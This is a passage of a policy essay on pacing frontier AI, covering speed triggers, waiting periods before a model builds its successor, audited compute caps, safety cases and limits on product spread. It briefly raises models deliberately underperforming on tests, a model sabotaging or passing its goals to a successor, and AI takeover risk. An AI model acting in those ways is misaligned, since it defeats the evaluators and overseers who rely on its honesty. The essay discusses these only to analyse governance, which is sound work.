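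Real data from early 2026 posed the same problem as the invented index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined whether a few strong releases had broken the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line for a 50 percent success rate, but well within the error range, and about on the line for an 80 percent success rate. A three-month trigger would have had to rely on that evidence.

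A measure this noisy is better suited to gradual adjustment than to an all-or-nothing halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes using an index like Epoch's to guide a government in tightening or loosening other limits on AI companies. A false reading would then take away some of a company's computing time rather than stop its work completely. Outside evaluators would test the companies' internal models and keep some of the benchmarks private, partly because a company might train its models to do badly on purpose.

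### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to help secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

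A speed trigger is good at catching a jump like this because a single large jump stands out from noise even over a short window, while slow accelerations are hard to distinguish from it. If the hypothetical index measured only exploit skills, seven extra months of progress would add 8.75 points, bringing the three-month rise to about 12.5 points against a threshold of 7.5. The halt would be triggered about 96 percent of the time.

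A general index would dilute the jump, since hacking is only one of many skills it covers, but would probably still show some of it. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue for a step up at Mythos with no change in the pace before or after it.

However, a trigger that relied on outside measurements would have gone off after Anthropic had already acted. The company restricted access to Mythos in April, METR published its first figure for the model on 8 May, and Epoch's review came in June. A halt on training could not have affected Mythos, because it was already trained. The trigger could have done some good if it had covered wider release and Anthropic had been less careful.

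It is also unclear whether speed was the right thing to measure. The danger came from what the model could do, and a cap on the level of exploit skills would also have caught it. If the same skills had arrived seven months later, exactly on trend, the speed trigger would not have fired, even though the model would have been just as capable. The early arrival gave defenders less time to repair their software. A speed limit makes sense for AI mainly where such preparation takes a known amount of time.

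### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind provides the opposite case. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has taken over some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

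A trigger based on Google's index would not have fired, apparently for good reason. But Gemini 4 Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A rule based only on the size of the rise might have stopped development at that point, while a rule like Anthropic's, which also depends on the cause, would have let Google continue based on its own explanation.

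That explanation soon looked less settled. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 29 November interview in which the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The October report and Kavukcuoglu's statement may both be true, because the report came before three of those models and AI can be a major help without significantly speeding up the whole process. Still, a regulator who had relied on the October report to keep a trigger switched off would have had to reconsider within weeks.

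The burst of releases is weak evidence by itself of a jump in capability, since a company can release four similar models in five weeks. New models would be simple to count, but the number would depend on a company's marketing schedule as much as on its progress.

### What a price has that an index lacks

The index behind the American market-wide rule is updated every second. An AI index is updated only when someone tests a new model, and the gaps between models cause errors even when every score is accurate. A company that improves at exactly the trend rate of 1.25 points a month, but finishes a model only every eight months, gains 10 points each time, so every one of its models would trigger the hypothetical halt. A company improving at the same rate with a new model every two months would never trigger it unless a score was wrong.

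A share price also directly determines the losses that the market rule is concerned with, whereas a benchmark score measures an AI model's dangers only indirectly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which leaves open how well it applies to messier real work. A model could improve quickly on such tasks and slowly at the things that make it dangerous, or the other way around.

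Prices can also recover during a halt. In Tokyo, a pause of a few minutes brought in buyers, and part of the fall reversed before trading began. A model's abilities would not change during a halt, so the benefit would have to come from people using the time to test the model, improve its safeguards or repair the systems it could attack.

Prices are also public, while the models that matter most for a speed limit may not be. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic shows up only when the chart includes internal models. A company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside knows the model exists. A trigger based on public releases would then come after that work had begun, when the next model might already be partly built.

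## Can the speed of AI development be limited directly?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" such development. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

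The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind less careful rivals, so the signers turned to the government. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

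Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. By the end of that month, at least two fairly definite designs existed. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build the next one. The other is a compute cap, which limits the computing power a company may use to make its models more capable. Both apply all the time, so nobody has to work out from a noisy index whether progress has suddenly sped up.

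### A wait before a model may build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for an American law on frontier AI, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reproduces the passage in full. Amodei writes that AI companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of their research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, AI might run the whole process without anyone taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

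The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these extremes. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which is shorter than Amodei himself recommended. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from competition and investors. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

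The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a much stricter version in the summer. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training. The group's best guess was nine months. The public would then probably get to use a model before its developer could use it for research, whereas now developers often use it for research first. The group also hoped to postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or give its successor its own goals.

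A law would have to specify when the waiting period starts, because training has no single end point and developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor. For a set number of days after filing, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems of more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for instance if a newly patched model could stop a harmful one.

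Under this design, the developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. According to annawang, a ban on further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the ban and could be used all at once when it ended.

The design ties the wait to an activity, which matters because an AI model doesn't become safer by sitting unused. The rule still requires some measurement, because it covers only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Amodei's version has a similar condition. Comparing two models is easier, though, than estimating whether progress has doubled in speed.

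### Why the same wait matters more when progress is fast

Write c for the time a company needs to build its next model once it can use the current one, and w for the wait. If researchers could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take c + w instead of c. The cycle would be longer by a factor of

(c + w) / c = 1 + w/c

A two-month wait would therefore lengthen a six-month cycle to eight months, an increase of a third. If AI had already cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would triple it. The table shows the factor by which each wait under discussion would lengthen the cycle, counting a month as 30 days.

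| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 1.16 | 1.67 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.47 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

If each generation needed the one before it, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, however quickly a company could build each one. This is why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

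These factors are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the best model that has completed its wait. Suppose a company's newest model would make its researchers twice as productive, and the model from two months ago makes them 1.8 times as productive. A two-month wait then slows the company's research by only 10 percent. If progress later becomes so fast that the newest model would make researchers ten times as productive and the older one only five times, the same wait halves their speed.

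A waiting period therefore slows fast development more than slow development, and nobody has to measure the speed. The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose the rule, because if they are right, the rule will hardly change anything.

### A ceiling on compute

The AI Futures Project's first proposal for limiting compute, published a week after the July statement, would require a frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, so that it could keep earning money, and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100 percent would amount to a pause, because the company could no longer train anything.

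A safety minimum is hard to enforce if companies can relabel ordinary research as safety research, and much research is both. The group's answer was to make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

Publication could also lead companies to leave their best algorithms out of safety experiments to keep them secret, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules worked. In its modeling, it assumed that published safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, for an effective total of 10 percent.

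In November two members of the group published a simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities and leave companies more freedom over the rest. Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of a 15 percent cap, but their illustration in the table uses a slightly looser one.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
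|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first row includes a small amount of compute that serves customers but also produces training data. If that compute were left out, a company could move capability work into the compute that serves its customers.

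### Keeping accounts of compute

A cap on compute works only if someone can check how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean call their method for checking this "verified compute allocation disclosures". Companies could start making these disclosures before any cap took effect.

A company first logs every job on its chips. The log records the type of chip and the hours it ran, along with details such as who started the job, which model it used and what data went in. It also records which other jobs an AI agent launched. The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

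Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable counts toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer. Such work includes training runs, experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, and the company's own use of AI agents for any of these tasks. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition and that many cases will be unclear. They think this is tolerable as long as a company can't make much progress on capabilities with compute assigned to the other categories.

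The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies them. The fuller version of the plan, by Dean and Larsen (2026), also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, has each report describe about 30 projects that the company classified as not improving capabilities. The projects would come from a random draw in which larger ones have a better chance. If a mislabeled project used a tenth of the compute in this category, the chance of finding it in 30 draws would be

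1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A project that used only a hundredth would turn up about a quarter of the time.

The reports would at first be part of the safety framework that California law requires frontier companies to publish. Dean and Larsen then want to move them to company accounts or another channel where false statements carry real penalties, so that directors have a reason to check the figures themselves.

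Dean and Larsen argue that this basic system is too weak for an actual slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to hide or mislabel compute. They think more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent could really be using 21 percent.

Waiting periods also depend on accounts of how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor who doesn't know what runs on a tenth of a company's chips can't know that a new model is unused during the waiting period.

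### How much time would the limits buy?

Nobody has observed how any of these limits affects a period of rapid self-improvement. The available figures are forecasts, and most come from a single model, the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff (the period in which AI speeds up its own development). The figures are medians across a wide range of outcomes. The first three rows below come from Lifland's reply to Amodei, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

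| Limit | Assumptions | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week delay of one large training run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
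| Compute cap of 15 percent | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

Lifland calls the assumptions in the first row generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so it would probably gain less time.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with superintelligence as the end point. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were short mainly because the AI models that researchers could still use were only slightly behind the newest. These results agree well with Lifland's, but they aren't independent confirmation, since an error in the shared model would affect both.

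Gould and Bostock compare these delays with the extra time Amodei had hoped for. In an earlier essay, he wrote that another year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year.

Anthropic has already taken the step in the third row. It postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate is only two or three days because research at Anthropic continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

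Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, and Lifland was describing how much it postpones dangerous AI. Neither accounts for how Anthropic used the time. The Straits Times reported Amodei as saying that the delay had freed staff for security work and helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work may matter more than a few days' delay, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

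When a delay comes also matters, not only how long it lasts. A fixed compute limit causes most of its delay early, while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period has more effect later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A month gained from a waiting period might therefore be more useful than a month gained from a compute limit.

Compute caps and waiting periods could work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It argues that the difference is small enough that if one rule is much easier to adopt, that rule should come first. Ideally, it would combine the two, since a cap has an immediate effect and a waiting period has a more lasting one. The paper is partly a response to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to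 restrict the use of new models inside companies.

The choice between a waiting period and a compute limit depends partly on why development is speeding up. If new models are doing most of the extra work, a waiting period acts directly on the cause. Tadepalli, who puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, favors limiting compute instead.

### What happens with less compute

The case for a cap depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in research compute makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut is permanent and applies equally to experiments, training runs and the AI agents that do research. The baseline is a company whose compute stays fixed at the amount before the cut.

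At first, progress in this model slows by the full factor of ten. It then partly recovers because researchers keep finding better algorithms, which get more out of the remaining chips. If better algorithms were very hard to find, the slowdown would stay close to tenfold. A cut two years before AI can fully automate coding has a slightly smaller effect, with a median slowdown of about fivefold.

This result makes a cap look stronger than a one-year delay suggests. The two figures answer different questions, however. A company that now spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities would have to cut that by a factor of 4.4 to meet a 15 percent cap, less than half the modeled cut. And 15 percent of a growing total is a growing amount. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, assumes that compute grows by about 180 percent a year, which means it multiplies by 2.8. At that rate, the company would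 be back at its old amount of capability compute after

ln 4.4 / ln 2.8 ≈ 1.44 years

or about 17 months. By then a company without a cap would have 4.4 times as much, so the capped company would still be behind, but it would be growing just as fast.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how growth in compute affects growth in AI capabilities. The length of task that AI can complete, called its time horizon, has grown at a steady rate, and so has the compute used for training and experiments. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Under these assumptions, if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast, so a horizon that doubles every four months would instead double every eight.

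In this model, a cap on the share of compute causes a one-time delay, while a limit on the growth of compute would slow progress for as long as it lasted. But the model assumes there will be no takeoff in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips. Waiting periods and compute caps are meant largely for that case, so the model is a better guide to the years before a takeoff than to the takeoff itself.

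Governments could also limit growth in compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches it, and a separate cap on single training runs to make evasion harder. The hard caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misuse or loss of control, and the tax is for social harms that grow gradually. The essay also suggests letting the caps rise over time at a rate that officials can adjust. Of all the designs here, a cap that rises this way comes closest to a strict rate-of-change limit, with compute as the measured quantity.

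All these forecasts are sensitive to their assumptions. AI can quickly learn to improve test scores, but it is harder to teach it to recognize when a better score means a more useful model. In ronbodkin's model, this second skill improves slowly, and AI can do nearly all expert work by February 2029. If the skill improves as fast as the others, the date moves to June 2027. This one disputed assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, several times more than a 60 to 90 day wait would. It also changes the effect of the wait, which is smaller in a slower takeoff.

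### Speed limits or evidence of safety

A company that develops AI slowly can still build something dangerous, and one that has good evidence of safety may have no reason to go slowly. Many people would therefore rather make development depend on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Amodei's essay includes this idea alongside the waiting period. The government could block the training or use of models above certain capability levels if safety and security hadn't improved to match.

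In the summer, the AI Futures Project considered a version of this ideal, if governments could do it well. Independent assessors with wide access to a company would estimate the danger from its work over the coming period, and the company would have to stay below a set limit. It could go faster where the evidence was good. If a company caught a model trying to sabotage its successor, it would have to reduce its risk by no longer using that model, whereas a compute cap would let it continue as long as it stayed under 15 percent. Assessors could also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs.

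The group's example shows how hard it would be to set the limit. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation in the United States alone could reduce this to about 40 percent. For three companies, that works out at a risk of about 1 percent per company each month. Over 17 months, for instance, the total would be

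1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can support that figure with component tests and records from decades of flights. Someone estimating the risk of AI takeover has no such records and could hardly tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent.

By November the group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is poor, but still wants the government to have the power to block models. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use a vague standard to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit applies to every company equally, and violations are easier to prove.

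A monthly risk limit may also lead companies to concentrate on keeping the current month's risk low and neglect safety research that pays off only years later.

The argument for speed limits is stronger in the near term, because auditors can count days and chip-hours but nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI takeover. Over time, the argument shifts in favor of safety cases, since they address the danger itself. The group's original plan allowed for both, with simple limits first and then risk assessments once assessors were good enough. Until then, compute limits would also have to cover research that could safely go faster.

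### Would slower self-improvement make AI safer?

An economic model suggests that slowing capability research might add little to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator limits how much service the customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan assumed a starting risk of 25 percent, the chance fell to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

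If Gan is right, the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers reserves the compute that would be best to redirect to safety research. But Gan's result holds for a particular limit on lost service and depends on how much customers gain when a takeoff ends sooner. Gan also assumes that more compute reliably produces useful safety knowledge. Safety research may also need time for people to think, or for incidents to happen that they can learn from.

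Others fear that a slowdown would be hard to reverse. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This objection applies mainly to a full pause. A compute cap would let companies earn more from customers, and a 14-day wait hardly affects sales. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the wait and the training delay, which is weak evidence that investors were not alarmed.

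In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) has the opposite worry, that mild limits rest on too much optimism. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

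Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could probably accept some delay even if China didn't slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But Larsen and Dean think that even the year their cap might provide would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more lasting arrangement.

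## Can the spread of AI products be metered?

Waiting periods and compute caps slow the making of new models. Governments and companies can also limit how fast finished products spread. Deployment velocity is the growth in a product's use over a set period. With U for the amount of use and w for the length of the period, it is

[U(t) − U(t − w)] / w

The best measure of use depends on the harm. Users are easy to count, but one user may ask a chatbot for a recipe while another runs a thousand AI agents. Counting sites or vehicles works better for products tied to a place or a machine, such as robotaxis. Tasks per week are a closer measure of the effect on jobs, and output per week is a closer measure of the burden on people who have to read or check it.

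The essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests limiting how often companies release frontier models, partly because release dates are public. Such a limit would be easy to check, but counting releases doesn't measure how widely AI products spread, because one release may reach a few thousand people and another hundreds of millions.

### The same product at two speeds

Suppose a city office can answer 1,000 letters a week and receives 800. An AI tool that writes complaints comes onto the market, and each person who uses it sends one extra letter every four weeks. With 400 users, the office gets 100 more letters a week and can still answer them all. With 4,000 users, it gets 1,000 more, and the backlog grows by 800 letters a week.

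Now suppose the office can hire and train enough staff every four weeks to answer another 100 letters a week. If the tool gains 400 users every four weeks, the office is serving all 4,000 after 40 weeks with no backlog. If all 4,000 arrive at once, the office needs 32 weeks before it can answer letters as fast as they come in, and by then 14,400 are waiting. Each letter is harmless and the final number of users is the same in both cases, so the backlog comes entirely from how fast the users arrive.

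Slow spread also reduces the harm from an unnoticed fault, because fewer people have the product when the fault is found. Software companies have a routine way of limiting this harm.

### Rollouts that stop themselves

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small share of its users, watches for errors and then widens the share. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers release automatic updates over seven days, to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and then 100 percent of users. At many large online services, monitoring software compares errors on updated machines with errors on the rest. If the gap passes a threshold, the software automatically stops the rollout and restores the old version.

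Say an app with a million users normally crashes for one user in 1,000 each day, and a bad update raises that to three in 1,000. In a 1 percent rollout, 10,000 people get the update, and about 30 of them have a crash instead of 10. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than six or seven, so the fault is obvious within a day. By then the update has caused about 20 extra crashes, compared with 2,000 if everyone had received it.

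On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike later began releasing that kind of update in stages.

A staged rollout catches faults that appear quickly and in individual users' data. It would have missed the trouble at the city office, because giving the complaint tool to 1 percent of its 4,000 users would have added only ten letters a week, and the software would have worked perfectly. A staged rollout would probably also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million wants help with a serious crime, a trial with 10,000 users will most likely include no such user.

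### Holding a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The release needed early users who were unlikely to misuse the model and had important systems to repair, unlike a staged rollout, which needs early users who resemble everyone else. It gave defenders a head start until attackers had a comparable model. Organizations outside the group had to wait for the model, but they could benefit from repairs to software they shared with the group.

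In November Anthropic disclosed a broader step. Amodei said the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for attempts to use a model for harm (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the aim was to make sure safeguards keep up with the pace of development.

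This pause is a halt with a restart rule, but no measurement of speed triggers it. It also doesn't directly limit deployment velocity, because Anthropic's existing models can keep gaining users as fast as before. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the paused launches among the company's voluntary steps, so Anthropic decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. The pause is too recent for anyone to know whether it has prevented misuse.

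### 2,500 cars a year

American car regulation sets a fixed numerical limit, which the AI companies' rules lack. Cars must meet federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt vehicles without steering wheels or driver-operated brakes if the maker shows that they are as safe as ordinary ones and that the exemption is in the public interest. A maker may sell up to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year, a figure still given in June by *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. An exemption lasts two or three years, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, so it covers at most 7,500 vehicles.

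For years the ceiling probably mattered less than the wait for an exemption. Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025) reported that NHTSA had reviewed several petitions for years without acting on them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

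The ceiling also limits unusual car designs more than it limits driverless driving. A fully self-driving car needs no exemption if it keeps the required human controls, according to Claims Journal. Waymo built much of its robotaxi fleet from Jaguars with ordinary steering wheels, so the 2,500 limit did not apply to them.

The ceiling did not change in the first half of 2026, but a new interim rule in July loosened the rules around it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), vehicles can now qualify even if the maker built them before its exemption took effect. A maker can therefore build up a stock while it waits, which could let it deploy vehicles faster in the first weeks after approval. A draft bill described in AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* would raise the ceiling to 90,000 vehicles a year, 36 times the present figure.

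Other changes could make the ceiling irrelevant without changing it. NHTSA is rewriting the standards and expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February, would also let makers leave out manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill was moving faster than the technology's safety record justified, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

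California's Department of Motor Vehicles controls robotaxis in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. A company moves up by producing evidence, however long that takes, and the department can move it back down. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck, the department asked Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. In October, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

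Officials made both decisions case by case, without a preset trigger. A limit such as halving the fleet reduces accidents by reducing the miles driven, but each mile is as dangerous as before unless the company uses the time to fix the software.

### Five papers per author

Research institutions face the volume of AI-written work more directly, because someone has to read every submission. Since September 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. It had received more than 40 from one person in a single round, and suspected that some researchers who applied in bulk were writing their proposals with AI. Few researchers had ever applied more than six times a year, so the limit mainly stops extreme cases.

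ICLR, a large machine learning conference, adopted what it calls a "rate-limit" for 2027. Nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded that number the year before, so this rule could hardly affect the total number of submissions. A stricter rule allows each author only one paper where none of the authors is qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions were papers of this kind, and about 40 percent of those came from authors with several, so the stricter rule could have affected about 8 percent of that year's submissions. ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

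STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a much lower limit and published enough information to test it. Its 2025 and 2026 editions drew about 800 submissions each. STOC says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The program committee feared that it could no longer discuss the papers properly, so it limited each author to five submissions. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions in total, or perhaps many more without new policies. The list STOC later published has 1,665.

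The total more than doubled under the limit because a cap per person doesn't cap the number of people, or even come close to most people's usual output. If N people submit an average of a papers each, and a paper has k authors on average, the total is

N × a / k

The rule caps each person's count at five but does not limit N. For example, suppose 2,000 people wrote the 800 papers of an earlier year, with three authors on each. That makes 2,400 author places, or 1.2 papers per person. If all 2,000 people reached five, they could submit 3,333 three-author papers without breaking the rule, and newcomers could add more.

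The limit may still have helped. Nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without it, and the increases of 50 and 66 percent at two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, are a poor guide because STOC's deadline was later, on 2 November, and AI tools may have improved in between. At the same time as the limit, STOC's call for papers introduced requirements that authors give their names, post the paper publicly and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. These requirements probably discouraged some submissions, which makes the effect of the five-paper limit harder to isolate. Because the list includes names, anyone could count how many authors reached five, and if few did, the limit made little difference to the total.

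The committee has 99 members, which makes about 17 papers per member, compared with 8 if there had been 800. To be certain of protecting the committee's time, STOC would have to cap the total and then choose among papers by lottery, price or a quick first reading, and each method would turn away some good work.

Another option is to let submissions grow only as fast as the number of reviewers. ICLR's one-paper rule partly does this, because authors who want to submit more need a coauthor who can review, and that coauthor adds to the conference's reviewing capacity. ICLR concedes that the rule tempts qualified reviewers to lend their names to papers they did not work on.

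The ceiling on exempted vehicles has the same gap as the STOC limit. Ten makers with exemptions could together sell 25,000 vehicles a year, and twenty could sell 50,000.

### A tax that rises with capability

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on the use of AI models that rises with a model's capability. The tax would apply to all use, no matter how many people or companies it came from. It is meant to control "displacement velocity", the essay's term for the speed at which AI takes over people's jobs. The essay assumes that stronger models tend to replace workers while weaker ones tend to help them, so a higher tax on stronger models would slow job losses and leave everyday tools cheap.

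Write C for a model's score on a capability index, C₀ for the score at which the tax begins and s for the increase per point. Above C₀, a simple version of the tax rate would be

s × (C − C₀)

If the tax began at 150 points and rose by 2 percentage points for each additional point, a model at 155 would be taxed at 10 percent and a model at 175 at 50 percent. A task that cost $10 before tax would cost $11 on the weaker model and $15 on the stronger.

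A tax preserves the most valuable uses better than a quota does, because the people who gain most from them will pay it. It also raises money at a time when revenue from wage taxes may be falling. But officials can't know beforehand how much use a tax will prevent, so the essay reserves hard caps for sudden dangers.

The essay also points out that the brake weakens as customers become willing to pay more. Falling prices would weaken it too. If the untaxed price of a task halved every year, the effect of a 50 percent tax would be gone after

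ln 1.5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.58 years

or seven months, when the taxed price would be back where the untaxed price had started. The tax would still keep use below what it would otherwise have been, but to hold the price steady the government would have to keep raising it.

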